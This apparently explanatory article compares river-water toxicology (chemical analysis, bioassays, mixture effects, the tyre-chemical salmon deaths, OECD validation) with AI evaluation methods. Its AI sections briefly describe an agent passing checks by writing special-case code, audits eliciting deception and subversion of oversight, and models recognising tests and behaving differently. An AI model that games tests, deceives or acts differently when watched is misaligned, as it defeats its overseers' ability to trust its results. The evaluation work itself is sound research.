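# Behavioural and biological-effect tests alongside targeted probes and benchmarks

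## What is the difference between measuring one property and testing a whole system?

Safety testing, whether of river water, medicines or software, relies on two broad approaches. In a targeted measurement, the tester measures a property chosen in advance, such as the concentration of a listed chemical or an AI model's score on a fixed set of questions. In a whole-system test, the tester exposes living things to the complete sample, or puts the complete system to work, and records what happens, whatever the cause. Water toxicologists have long used both approaches. People who evaluate AI systems face much the same choice, as well as a few problems that toxicologists don't have.

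The difference is easiest to see in a single sample of water. In *Following the Mixtures of Organic Micropollutants with In Vitro Bioassays*, Hommel, König and colleagues (2025) sampled the River Elbe from its Czech source to the North Sea in the summer of 2023. They passed each sample through a cartridge that retains organic pollutants, then dissolved the retained pollutants in methanol at a thousand times their concentration in the river. Using a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, they searched the extracts for a list of 713 known or suspected pollutants. Across all the samples, they could quantify 487 of them.

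For the biological tests, the team dosed living cells with the extract at eleven concentrations and waited a day. A bioassay is a test like this, which exposes cells or organisms to a sample. Three of the team's four assays used reporter genes. *The use of diagnostic tools to assess the risks of chemicals* describes how these work: a chemical activates a receptor or a similar switch in the cell, the switch turns on an added gene, and the gene's product gives off a measurable signal, such as light. One of these assays responded to estrogen-like chemicals, one to chemicals that activate the cell's machinery for breaking down foreign substances, and one to oxidative stress. In the fourth assay, the team checked whether nerve cells died or grew shorter extensions.

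Chemical analysis produces a table of concentrations, while each biological assay produces one figure, the amount of a reference chemical that would have had the same effect. For estrogenic effects, the team divided the concentration of the reference chemical that produces 10% of the maximum response by the enrichment at which the river extract produces the same response. If 5 nanograms per litre of a hormone produces that response, and the river water needs tenfold enrichment to produce it, then the water is as estrogenic as clean water with 0.5 nanograms per litre of that hormone. This calculation doesn't require knowing which chemicals were responsible. In the three assays where the team compared the chemical and biological results, the chemicals they had quantified explained at most 1.2% of the river water's effect.

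### Four examinations of one AI system

A company might want to know whether it can trust a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs on its own) to fix bugs.

The usual first step is a benchmark. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. For the coding agent, the task might be to repair a few hundred broken programs, and the metric might be the share that then pass their unit tests (small automatic checks).

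Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, describe two agents that pass the same benchmark in different ways. Agent A writes special code for each failing check, while Agent B works out what is wrong and repairs it. If M is the metric, φ the property a company cares about, and π_A and π_B the two agents' ways of acting, then M(π_A) = M(π_B) although φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B). M therefore does not identify φ here, and running the same benchmark more often won't reveal the difference.

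A probe tests for a property using a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent its input as it works. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, here repairs that cheat the checks and repairs that do not, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. In the simplest design, the classifier computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the model. Because the examples must be labelled first, a probe can only test for a property that somebody has already thought of.

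In a behavioural test, evaluators watch how the agent gets its results and vary the situation to see what changes. Cherep and colleagues suggest looking at the size and structure of the agent's edits, which would immediately distinguish agent A from agent B. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool for automated audits, moves further from fixed tasks. An auditor model builds a scenario from a short written instruction, called a seed, and has a long exchange with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript. Using 111 seeds and 14 models, Anthropic elicited deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with human misuse.

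In the last method, an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system and compare what they achieve. Here, programmers would fix bugs with or without the agent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction between a benchmark, which scores a model's outputs against a fixed test set, and a trial, which measures the causal effect of access to AI on human behaviour, performance or wellbeing. The paper also makes the fair criticism that "uplift" has no settled meaning. RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions.

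### Sorting the methods

Tests differ in whether the tester chose the property in advance and in whether the tester examines what a thing contains or what it does. These two distinctions are easy to confuse.

| | Internal (what it contains) | External (what it does) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Concentration of a listed chemical; probe | Single-receptor bioassay; benchmark |
| Open-ended | Non-target chemical screening; search for concepts in a model's activations without a preset list | Fish-embryo test; open-ended behavioural test; uplift trial |

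People often forget the lower left cell, chemical analysis that doesn't start from a list of substances. In *Towards a holistic and solution-oriented monitoring of chemical status*, Brack, Escher and colleagues (2018) describe non-target screening, in which the laboratory records every signal the mass spectrometer can detect, including those from substances no one has yet identified. By then, stations on the Rhine had screened almost 2,000 samples this way.

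The categories in the table are not sharply separated, though. Weichert, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset on target chemical and bioassay analysis*, took 25 litres of water at each of six sites on the Holtemme, a small German river. For every sample, they measured listed chemicals, ran assays for single receptors, tested whether the extract killed human cells, and finally exposed zebrafish embryos to it and counted deaths, deformities and hatchings. Each step leaves more open about what form the harm will take. An estrogen assay fixes the effect in advance and leaves only the cause open, so it is a targeted measurement of an effect and can miss other kinds of harm. As Brack and colleagues point out, a chemical that disrupts the body's production of hormones without acting on the receptor can do similar damage and give no signal.

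Even the broadest test can miss effects that narrower ones detect. Brack and colleagues recommend whole-organism tests as the base of any battery, but they add cell assays because short tests on organisms do not cover slow effects, such as damage to genes or the hormone system. Sampling also limits what the tests can detect, because chemicals that the cartridge on the riverbank does not retain reach neither the mass spectrometer nor the fish.

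The same goes for AI. Petri's auditor improvises, but from seeds that people wrote. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 of them, and its judge applies the same rubric throughout. In an uplift trial, participants use the AI as they like but the outcome measure is fixed in advance, so the trial sits nearer the middle than the table suggests. Benchmarks also vary, and fewer than 10% of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The scoring rule can also narrow or widen a test. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls suits an agent with a set workflow but is misleading for an open-ended agent, which may reach the goal another way.

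### Errors and validity

Any test in the table can go wrong in a few standard ways. Suppose the coding agent makes 1,000 repairs and cheats the checks in 100 of them.

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the test flags. A probe that flags 90 of the 100 cheating repairs has a sensitivity of 90%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the property that the test leaves alone. If the probe passes 855 of the 900 honest repairs, its specificity is 95%.
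- A false positive is an alarm with nothing behind it, like the 45 honest repairs that the probe flagged.
- A false negative is a missed case, like the 10 cheating repairs that it passed.
- Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a set of word problems can score well without reasoning.
- External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. A trial with students on half-hour exercises may say little about professional engineers.

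Sensitivity and specificity do not settle how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how common the property is. In the example, 90 of the 135 alarms are right, or two in three. If only 10 repairs in 1,000 cheated, the same probe would catch 9 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so that roughly one alarm in seven would be right. Computer scientists call this last share precision, and they call sensitivity recall. Singapore AISI gives a sensible pair of examples: the maker of a hiring tool may put recall first, so as not to miss deserving candidates, while in content moderation precision may matter more. (Toxicologists also use "sensitive" for a method that picks up very low concentrations, which is a different thing.)

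Whether a test result is an error depends on the question it is used to answer. *Estrogens and Progestogens in Environmental Waters* reports samples in which chemical analysis found less than 10 nanograms per litre of estradiol, the main natural estrogen. The review treats 10 as the biologically relevant level. A yeast bioassay on the same water gave a response equivalent to more than 20 nanograms per litre, enough to harm aquatic organisms. The estradiol measurement may have been correct, and is a false negative only if it is used to judge whether the water was estrogenic. Bioassays can produce the opposite error. Hommel and colleagues caution that cell assays can respond even to clean water, particularly after enrichment, so a response alone does not prove there is a risk. They compare the response with a trigger value, the level above which harm is likely enough to act on.

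Researchers distinguish further kinds of validity. Content validity concerns whether a test covers the whole property or only a convenient part of it. Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference in a trial, which is doubtful if the control group was secretly using a chatbot. Scores on tests of the same ability should also correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* places these two conditions at the core of the original idea of construct validity.

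External validity currently looks like the weakest point. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the construct, content and external validity of 19 studies of worrying AI properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. None was rated high for external validity. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the finding concerns the quality of the tests and is little evidence of what current models can do.

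### How far the comparison with chemistry goes

"Chemical-style measurement" is a comparison for benchmarks and probes, not an established term in AI evaluation. The field has mostly borrowed from other fields. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw on transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, and Cherep and colleagues draw on psychology, economics and the study of animal behaviour.

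The comparison holds best for causes nobody thought to test for. A cell responds to an estrogenic chemical whether or not chemists know about it, and an agent in a varied environment may do something harmful for a reason no benchmark designer considered. The comparison also holds, more loosely, for combined effects. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026) acknowledges that conventional chemical methods cannot, in general, determine the cumulative risk from mixtures, and calls on member states to run effect-based monitoring (the regular use of bioassays) for estrogenic substances for at least two years. Singapore AISI similarly observes that a model with strong leaderboard results may still fail once a company combines it with its own data, filters and workflows. But toxicologists have a workable rule for mixtures, which is that chemicals acting through the same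 pathway add up in proportion to their potency, while AI evaluators have no accepted equivalent for adding up the parts of a system.

Comparing benchmarks to chemical measurements also makes benchmarks look more exact than they are. A nanogram per litre means the same thing in every laboratory. *The Benchmark Trap (2026)* argues that benchmarks, unlike rulers or scales, measure abstract constructs that have no definite metric. A chemist who measures estradiol may have chosen the wrong substance but is certainly measuring estradiol, whereas people can dispute whether a benchmark measures "reasoning" or "harmlessness" at all. An AI system is also less fixed than a bottle of river water. Weidinger and colleagues note that the same input can produce different outputs, and that developers deliberately leave the range of uses open.

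A more important difference is that a model, unlike water, can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added measures to make its scenarios more realistic.

The other difference is that a developer can train an AI system on the test. Manufacturers respond to water regulation in a loosely similar way. Brack and colleagues describe how regulating one chemical often leads to its replacement by an unregulated one with similar risks. A bioassay can still detect the substitute if it is also estrogenic. Training can defeat a behavioural test more thoroughly, because it can remove the bad behaviour from the tested scenarios and leave it in place elsewhere. Cherep and colleagues recommend turning the results of behavioural tests into training signals to improve agents, along with retesting on held-out data not used in training.

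## What does chemical analysis of water miss?

Water can harm the animals in it even when a chemical analysis finds only low concentrations, for any of three reasons. The harmful substance may not be on the laboratory's list. Many substances, each too dilute to do harm alone, may be harmful together. Or a known substance may react with air, light or microbes to form a transformation product that nobody has thought to measure.

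Toxicologists can estimate the combined size of these gaps by calculating how much of a water sample's biological effect the measured chemicals explain. To do this, they need a rule for combining the effects of individual chemicals, which comes from experiments on mixtures.

### Mixtures of chemicals that do nothing alone

Toxicologists often judge a chemical by its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest tested concentration at which they cannot tell exposed cells or animals from unexposed ones. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) combined eight weak estrogens, each well below that level, and tested them on yeast cells that change colour measurably in response to estrogens. The eight included bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and genistein, a plant compound.

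Kortenkamp explained in the talk *Endocrine Disruption* that the team first tested each chemical alone over a wide range of concentrations and fitted a curve to the results. They used each curve to estimate the concentration that would produce 1% of the maximum effect, which is too small an effect to measure directly. They then mixed all eight chemicals, each at half its estimated concentration. None of them should have produced a measurable response alone, but the mixture produced a clear one.

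The team also compared the response with three ways of predicting it.

- Effect summation simply adds up the eight separate effects.
- Independent action assumes that each chemical works by its own route. If E_i is the effect of chemical i as a fraction of the maximum, the joint effect is 1 − (1 − E_1)(1 − E_2)…(1 − E_8).
- Concentration addition treats the chemicals as stronger and weaker versions of one substance. If EC(i) is the concentration at which chemical i alone produces some chosen effect, and C_i is its concentration in the mixture, then the mixture produces that effect when C_1/EC(1) + C_2/EC(2) + … + C_8/EC(8) = 1.

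Concentration addition matched the observed response closely, and the other two predictions fell well short of it.

Suppose the eight chemicals were one chemical in eight bottles. If each bottle supplied half the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect, the total would be four times that concentration, so we would expect an effect. If the effect rises with the square of the dose, as it roughly does for the steeper of these curves, each half-dose alone produces about 0.25% of the maximum effect. Effect summation, which adds these separate effects, predicts 2%, whereas the combined dose produces about 14%. With shallower curves, the two predictions are closer and it takes more chemicals to produce a visible effect.

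Even under independent action, many small effects can combine into a large one. By that formula, 100 chemicals that each produce 1% of the maximum effect produce 63% together, and 100 that each produce 0.1% produce 9.5%. So it matters whether "no observed effect" means zero, and often it doesn't. When Kortenkamp checked the no-observed-effect concentration of one form of the pesticide DDT against the fitted curve, the effect there was 9% of the maximum. Noisy experiments with few test concentrations tend to give a higher no-observed-effect concentration, which makes the chemical look safer.

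Yeast cells have no liver and no hormonal feedback, and Kortenkamp agreed with a questioner that the result might not carry over to whole animals. It is also uncertain whether the effects of chemicals that act in different ways add up. In *Mixture effects in samples of multiple contaminants*, Altenburger, Scholze and colleagues (2018) chose twelve water pollutants for their different modes of action and tested two mixtures of them in 19 bioassays. Most of the assays for specific effects gave the response that concentration addition predicts. In tests on whole organisms, such as algal growth and the survival of fish embryos, the response fell between concentration addition and independent action. The exceptions mostly had ordinary explanations, such as a chemical that did not dissolve properly. Concentration addition therefore seems a reasonable default for dilute mixtures, though it does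 not always hold.

### Calculating the explained share

Concentration addition makes it possible to turn a table of concentrations into a predicted biological effect. The first step is to express each chemical's strength relative to a reference chemical, such as the hormone estradiol in an estrogen assay:

REP_i = EC(reference) / EC(i)

A chemical that needs ten times the reference's concentration to produce the same effect has a relative potency of 0.1.

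Now suppose a laboratory enriches river water F times. The extract contains F × C_i of each chemical, and by concentration addition it produces the chosen effect when the sum of F × C_i / EC(i) equals 1. Multiplying both sides by EC(reference) gives F × (sum of C_i × REP_i) = EC(reference). The sum in brackets is the concentration of the reference chemical that would have the same effect as all the measured chemicals together:

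BEQ_chem = sum of C_i × REP_i

BEQ stands for bioanalytical equivalent concentration. The observed counterpart comes from the bioassay, by the division already described for the Elbe. EC(sample) is the enrichment at which the extract produces the chosen effect:

BEQ_bio = EC(reference) / EC(sample)

The share of the effect that the measured chemicals explain is then BEQ_chem / BEQ_bio.

An invented sample with three measured chemicals shows how the numbers work.

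| Chemical | Concentration (ng/L) | Relative potency | Contribution (ng/L of reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total (BEQ_chem) | | | 1.5 |

If the bioassay gives 6 ng/L, the three chemicals explain 1.5/6, or 25%, of the effect. Chemical B is by far the most abundant but contributes the least, so ranking the chemicals by concentration would have put the wrong one first. If the reference chemical produces the chosen effect at 60 ng/L, the water should need 40-fold enrichment to produce it, based on the chemical results, but tenfold was enough in the bioassay.

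A relative potency is a single number only if the concentration-effect curves for the two chemicals have the same shape or are both straight lines through zero. The curves are usually close to straight at low effects, which is one reason laboratories compare samples at 10% of the maximum effect rather than 50%.

### Two rivers

Of the 487 chemicals that Hommel and colleagues quantified on the Elbe, 133 were active in at least one assay. These 133 explained between 0.002% and 1.2% of the effects of the river water, although the paper's results for single assays differ slightly from that range, reaching 1.5% in one case. In the nerve-cell assay, the share explained in river water averaged about 1.3%, but the median was under 0.07% because a few unusual samples pulled the average up. The team did not calculate this share for estrogenic effects.

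An older study of the Danube at first seems more favourable to chemical analysis. In *Linking in Vitro Effects and Detected Organic Micropollutants in Surface Water*, Neale, Ait-Aissa and colleagues (2015) took 22 samples from the river and its tributaries, extracting each from up to 500 litres of water. They looked for 272 chemicals, found 94, and ran seven biological tests.

| Effect | Largest share explained in any sample |
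|---|---|
| Activation of the estrogen receptor | 80% |
| Activation of the aryl hydrocarbon receptor (a sensor for foreign chemicals) | 71% |
| Activation of the pregnane X receptor (another such sensor) | 0.1% |
| Response to oxidative stress | 0.2% |
| Response to DNA damage | 0.07% |
| Death of fish embryos | 0.2% |
| Inflammatory response | No detected chemical known to be active |

Five chemicals were enough to reach the 80%. Hormone receptors respond strongly to a few potent substances, so an analyst who measures those substances can explain much of the effect. By contrast, a great many chemicals each contribute a little to general stress and death. Wang, Lundqvist and Cedergreen (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Toxicity End Points in Unicellular Bioassays*, divide assays into these two categories but add that an assay can change category with the sample. For example, a few dioxin-like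 chemicals account for most of the activation of the aryl hydrocarbon receptor in sediment, while in water the activation usually comes from many weak chemicals. Similarly, in the Elbe study, known chemicals explained 72% of the nerve-cell effect of one industrial wastewater but almost none of the effect in the river.

The Danube's 80% comes from the sample with the weakest estrogenic effect. The measured chemicals explained only 3.1% of the effect in the most estrogenic sample, and less than 7% in half of the 16 samples that allowed a comparison. One likely reason is that the two most potent estrogens on the list, natural estradiol and the synthetic hormone in contraceptive pills, were below the detection limit in every sample. An estrogen assay can respond to hormones at concentrations too low for chemical analysis to detect, so even this relatively well-understood effect can be hard to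 explain from measured concentrations.

### Unknown chemicals or missing data?

When the calculation explains 1% of an effect, the other 99% may come from known chemicals as well as unknown ones. A chemical that the laboratory has measured enters the sum as zero if nobody has tested its potency in the relevant assay. On the Elbe, Hommel and colleagues had potency values for only 74, 90 and 92 of the 487 chemicals in the three assays they modelled. On the Danube, Neale and colleagues found values for between 0 and 13 of the 94 chemicals, depending on the assay.

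If the untested chemicals in the Elbe samples contribute as much on average as the tested ones, the explained share would rise roughly five- to sevenfold, from 1.2% to about 8% at most. Neale and colleagues made a similar estimate for fish embryos. About 74% of the chemicals in a published database harm the embryos, so perhaps 70 of the 94 detected chemicals do too. Extending the contribution of the 12 with known potencies to all 70 raises the explained share only to 1.6%. Both estimates could be far too low if one of the untested chemicals were extremely potent. Still, the gap is a factor of a hundred or more in many samples, and ordinary missing data seem to account for a factor of less than ten.

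The Danube data for oxidative stress support the same conclusion. A US government database had results from that assay for 49 of the 94 detected chemicals and listed 13 as active. The other 36 were inactive when tested, so counting them as zero in the sum was correct. The 45 untested chemicals would have to be hundreds of times more potent than the tested ones to explain the gap between the summed and measured effects.

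The cleanest check is to measure the potency of each chemical. For *In Vitro Bioassay Evidence for Chemical Mixture Propagation from the Environment* (2026), Escher, Scholze and colleagues extracted chemicals from wastewater, river water, drinking water, fish, milk and human blood. They estimated the concentrations of 24 chemicals found in at least three of these extracts, tested each chemical alone, then mixed them in the proportions they had found. The artificial mixtures behaved almost exactly as concentration addition predicts. But the 24 chemicals explained at most 10% of the original extracts' effect in one assay, and less than 1% in the others.

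This makes two explanations less likely. Missing potency values can't be responsible, because the team had measured them all. The chemicals also don't seem to amplify each other's effects unexpectedly, at least for these 24. The remaining explanation is the chemicals the team did not quantify, including many known ones. Their screening detected 547 chemical signals, of which they could identify 63 with certainty. Many more signals had no name at all.

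Some of the unexplained effect may not come from pollution. Fish, milk and blood contain their own hormones and fatty acids, which activate some of the same receptors. In the tidal part of the Elbe, the predicted effect fell as seawater diluted the pollutants, but the observed effect did not fall with it. Hommel and colleagues suggest that natural substances cause a growing share of the effect there. The unexplained share is therefore best read as an upper limit on what unknown pollutants contribute.

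Longer lists of chemicals would help, but slowly. Hommel and colleagues expect that the lists would need hundreds to thousands more chemicals, each tested for potency in every assay.

### How dead salmon led to a tyre chemical

When a single substance causes most of the harm, toxicologists can find it more directly with effect-directed analysis. They split a toxic sample into parts, test each part, and keep splitting the toxic ones until they reach the cause. The best-known recent case concerns coho salmon in the American Pacific Northwest.

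Adult coho salmon return from the sea to spawn in the streams around Seattle, and many die when it rains. The engineer Edward Kolodziej told The Scientist that anecdotal reports go back to the 1980s. Biologists began documenting the deaths systematically in the 1990s, in streams whose physical habitat had already been restored, according to *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* (2026). In the worst streams, more than 90% of the returning adults can die in a year.

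The salmon deaths followed storms and were more common where there was more traffic, which suggested that something on the roads was the cause. Identifying it was difficult because, as the chemist Zhenyu Tian says in Chemistry World's *Tyre compound driving mystery salmon deaths identified*, stormwater contains thousands of chemical signals, most of them unknown. Testing only for chemicals on the usual lists was therefore unlikely to find it.

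*Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone* recounts how McIntyre and colleagues then narrowed down the source by finding that particles worn from tyres killed adult coho. Chum salmon, a closely related species, showed no symptoms.

Tian, Kolodziej and colleagues (2021), in *A ubiquitous tire rubber–derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, soaked particles of new and aged tyre tread in water and searched the liquid for the chemical that was killing the fish. The liquid contained more than 2,000 different molecules, according to *Recent applications of mass spectrometry in the analysis of transformation products*. The team separated them by chromatography, in which a liquid flows through a column of material that holds some molecules back longer than others, so different molecules come out at different times and can be collected in separate portions.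 The team kept separating the toxic portions until a single molecule remained that could kill the fish.

They still had to identify the substance, which was missing from the chemical databases they consulted, as NWPB's *Scientists Pinpoint Chemical That's Been Killing Northwest Coho Salmon* reports. Eventually they traced it to 6PPD, an additive in nearly all tyres. 6PPD protects rubber by reacting with ozone before the ozone can crack it, and this reaction produces 6PPD-quinone, the substance that kills the salmon.

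Finally, the substance had to be present in the streams at harmful levels. Greer, Dalsky and colleagues (2026), at the US Geological Survey, put the concentration that kills half of exposed coho within a day at 41 to 95 ng/L, and report that urban streams often reach such levels during storms.

A laboratory could have measured the parent chemical, 6PPD, accurately in every stream, compared the results with its known toxicity and wrongly declared the water safe. *Summary of acute aquatic toxicity data for 6PPD and 6PPD-q* (2024), from ITRC, a coalition of US state regulators, reports that it takes 251 µg/L of 6PPD to kill half of coho in a day, more than 2,000 times the lethal concentration of 6PPD-quinone.

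Targeted measurement becomes useful again once the cause is known. Chemists can now buy pure 6PPD-quinone to calibrate their instruments, and this has already corrected the first estimate of the lethal concentration from 790 ng/L to 95 ng/L. In June 2024, about three decades after biologists began documenting the deaths, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued screening levels for the substance. ITRC describes these levels as non-binding.

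The method worked here because one very potent molecule caused most of the deaths. If hundreds of weak chemicals produce an effect together, each split of the sample spreads them more thinly, and there may be no single toxic portion left to follow. Toxicologists have therefore generally preferred assays for specific mechanisms in effect-directed analysis, although Wang and colleagues point out that relying on these assays makes it harder to find poisons that act in unfamiliar ways.

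### Does behaviour change before animals die?

The evidence from polluted water is thin and gives only limited support to the idea that watching how fish swim reveals pollution at lower concentrations than counting dead fish. The reasoning is that a poisoned animal would behave oddly before it dies.

Escher and colleagues exposed zebrafish embryos to their extracts and looked for deaths and changes in behaviour and development. At the concentration that killed 10% of the embryos, these changes were subtle, and often the embryos looked no different from those exposed to blank extracts made from pure water. The embryo results also varied more than the cell results. For the water, fish and milk extracts, embryos died at about the same concentrations as cells in a dish, so the team concluded that testing embryos added little and left them out of the later analysis.

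That result is fairly strong evidence against using embryo behaviour to screen complex mixtures, but weaker evidence about single chemicals. Researchers often use zebrafish embryos to study individual nerve poisons, whose specific effect on movement may be easier to detect than the diffuse combined effect of many weak pollutants. Embryos also do much less than adult fish, so there is less behaviour to disturb.

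Nerve cells provide a partial parallel. In the same study, water extracts shortened the cells' extensions at concentrations three to seven times lower than those that killed the cells. On the Elbe, the margin was at most twofold. Nerve cells can therefore be damaged at concentrations too low to kill them, but the margin depends on the water, and shortened cell extensions are not equivalent to impaired swimming in a fish.

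Other non-lethal effects occur at very low concentrations. Hommel and colleagues cite an experiment by Kidd and colleagues in which prolonged exposure to 5 to 6 ng/L of a synthetic estrogen feminised male fathead minnows. A short test could easily have missed this, whether it only counted deaths or filmed the fish swimming. It seems safer to ask which non-lethal effect a particular chemical is likely to have than to assume that behaviour is the most sensitive measure.

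### What bioassays miss

Bioassays have gaps too, most obviously that they don't identify the cause of an effect. The estrogenic effect exceeded the trigger value in 14% of surface-water samples from the Elbe. That is a useful warning, but a water manager also needs chemical analysis to know which factory or sewage works to visit.

Substances lost in extraction never reach the cells, so the tests miss them too. Escher and colleagues report an average recovery of about 70% for their water extraction method, which misses metals entirely and captures oily chemicals poorly. In the Elbe, many of the strongest activators of the aryl hydrocarbon receptor stick to organic matter, and the extraction cartridge does not capture them. The explained share therefore covers only the extract's effect, and the river itself may be more toxic than BEQ_bio indicates.

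A battery of assays also covers only the pathways its designers chose. Escher and colleagues ran 22 assays, an unusually large number, and paid special attention to thyroid hormones, but covered only 8 of the 26 known ways a chemical can begin to disrupt the thyroid system. Broad tests of toxicity avoid some of this problem, but their results depend heavily on the organism. When Wang and colleagues tested 279 wastewater samples, algae responded to more than 92% of them, while three lines of animal cells responded to between 21% and 53%. The researchers suspect that part of the difference comes from the cells' growth medium, because its proteins and fats bind some chemicals and keep them away from the cells.

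The salmon case shows that the choice of test species can matter a great deal. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (2026) notes that zebrafish and fathead minnows, which regulators commonly use for testing, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to 6PPD-quinone than coho. A standard fish test on Seattle stormwater could well have shown no harm from 6PPD-quinone at the levels that were killing the salmon. People noticed the problem because the sensitive species happened to be large and valued, and was dying where they could see it.

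Finally, a sample can be too toxic for the test. An estrogen assay relies on living cells to produce a signal, so no signal appears if other chemicals in the extract kill the cells first. Hommel and colleagues lost the estrogen result for 40 of their 133 samples this way. They got no reading on the left, middle or right of the river at Zehren, a short distance downstream of the Meissen sewage works, and they suspect the sewage effluent was the cause. Recording those three samples as free of estrogens would have been a serious mistake, because the effluent itself needed only about twofold enrichment to produce an estrogenic response.

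## How is a biological-effect test shown to be reliable?

Before regulators act on a bioassay, they need to know whether another laboratory would get the same result and whether that result is related to harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes shared guidelines for testing chemicals, calls the first quality reliability and the second relevance. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) defines a test as reliable if its results repeat within and between laboratories over time using the same protocol. A test is relevant if it correctly measures or predicts the biological effect of interest, which makes relevance close to construct validity. For example, a test that makes cells glow identically in every laboratory is still of little use to a river manager if the glow does not predict harm to fish. Validation means establishing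 both reliability and relevance for a specific purpose.

### The OECD's eight principles

Participants at an OECD workshop in Solna, Sweden, agreed on eight principles in 1996, which are still the core of the guidance. The developers of a test should:

1. explain why scientists and regulators need it;
2. explain how the measured response relates to the effect in living animals, and describe the test's limits, such as cells that cannot metabolise a chemical as an animal would;
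3. publish a detailed protocol, including the rules for analysing data and reaching a decision, and submit the results to independent review;
4. show how much results vary within a laboratory, between laboratories and over time;
5. demonstrate the test on a series of reference chemicals, preferably under code so that the testers do not know which is which;
6. compare the results with existing toxicity data and with information from the species of concern;
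7. make all the supporting data available for review;
8. normally, follow Good Laboratory Practice, the OECD's quality rules for safety studies.

How much validation developers must do depends on the test. The OECD notes that relevance is easier to establish when the measured effect is close to the effect of concern. For example, a test that counts dead fish needs less explanation than one that measures light from a human cell. Regulators also accept many older tests that were not formally validated by these criteria, because they have a long record of use. Some of these older tests are now the standard for judging new ones, so a new cell test may have to match an animal test that was never validated as strictly.

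The 2005 text is still current, but a revision is under way, and its drafters expect to submit it for approval in 2027, according to *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities*, a web page from NICEATM, the US government's centre for alternatives to animal testing. The revision is meant to give clearer criteria for when a test is ready for validation and more practical advice on training other laboratories to run it, according to the programme for an ESTIV congress session, *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026). Lack of funding is a more basic obstacle. NICEATM reports that in January 2023 the national coordinators of the OECD's testing programme complained that there was too little money to try out new methods beyond the laboratory that developed them.

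### Controls and curves

Most validation takes place within a single laboratory. In *Adaption and application of cell-based bioassays to whole-water samples*, Johnson, Finlayson and colleagues (2024) tested treated wastewater and water from a polluted Australian creek on fish cells, algae, bacteria and other cells.

The team included a positive control, a chemical known to produce the effect, on every plate (a tray of small wells). They tested it at eight concentrations, each a quarter of the one before, covering more than a 16,000-fold range. If the chemical did not produce its usual response, the team would know that something was wrong with the cells or the procedure, and that a low reading from the creek water meant nothing.

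Negative controls contained only culture medium or pure water. The team used the small variation among these wells to set the detection limit, the smallest effect they would count as real. The limit was 10% of the maximum effect in most assays and 20% in the bacterial assay.

The team then fitted a curve to the results for each sample. They used a Hill equation, whose standard form is

E = 100 × Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + EC50ⁿ)

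where E is the effect as a percentage of the maximum, C is the concentration (or, for a water sample, the enrichment), EC50 is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and n sets the steepness. If n is 1, the concentration that produces a 10% effect is one ninth of the EC50. If n is 2, it is one third. Two samples with the same EC50 can therefore differ threefold at the low effects that matter most in dilute water, which is a good reason to measure the whole curve.

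A curve also helps expose errors. A real toxic effect should grow as the sample becomes more concentrated, so a single high reading in the middle of the series suggests a contaminated well. Johnson and colleagues ran every dilution in duplicate and repeated each test in at least two independent trials. Duplicates on the same plate reveal careless pipetting, but only an independent trial can reveal a mistake in preparing that day's cells, because both duplicates share it.

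### Blanks and recovery

River water usually has to be concentrated before cells respond to it, and the extraction that concentrates it can add or remove toxicity. To check for added toxicity, laboratories put clean water through the whole extraction and test the resulting extract, called a process blank.

Neale, Brack and colleagues (2018) tested blanks from two extraction methods. Blanks from a large-volume method with a single type of absorbent had no effect in their assays. The other method used cartridges with several layers of absorbent and recovered more of the chemicals the team had added to the water. A chemist comparing recovery alone would have chosen this second method, but in several assays its blanks began to kill cells at about 20-fold enrichment, and they killed fish embryos within five days.

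The team recommend testing samples only up to enrichments at which the blank has no effect. If a laboratory must test at higher enrichments, it can express both the sample and the blank as equivalents of the reference chemical and subtract the blank from the sample. For example, if the sample is equivalent to 6 nanograms per litre and the blank to 1, the corrected result is 5. Subtracting the enrichment factors would make no sense, because a lower factor means a more toxic sample.

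To find out how much toxicity the large-volume method loses, the team added a mixture of 579 chemicals to water from a pristine stream and extracted it. They also extracted the stream water without the mixture, and tested the mixture directly. The recovery of the effect is then

recovery = (BEQ of spiked extract − BEQ of unspiked extract) / BEQ of mixture

where BEQ is again the equivalent concentration of the reference chemical. In the assay for dioxin-like chemicals, the three values were 120, 24 and 156 femtomoles per litre, so the method recovered about 61% of the effect.

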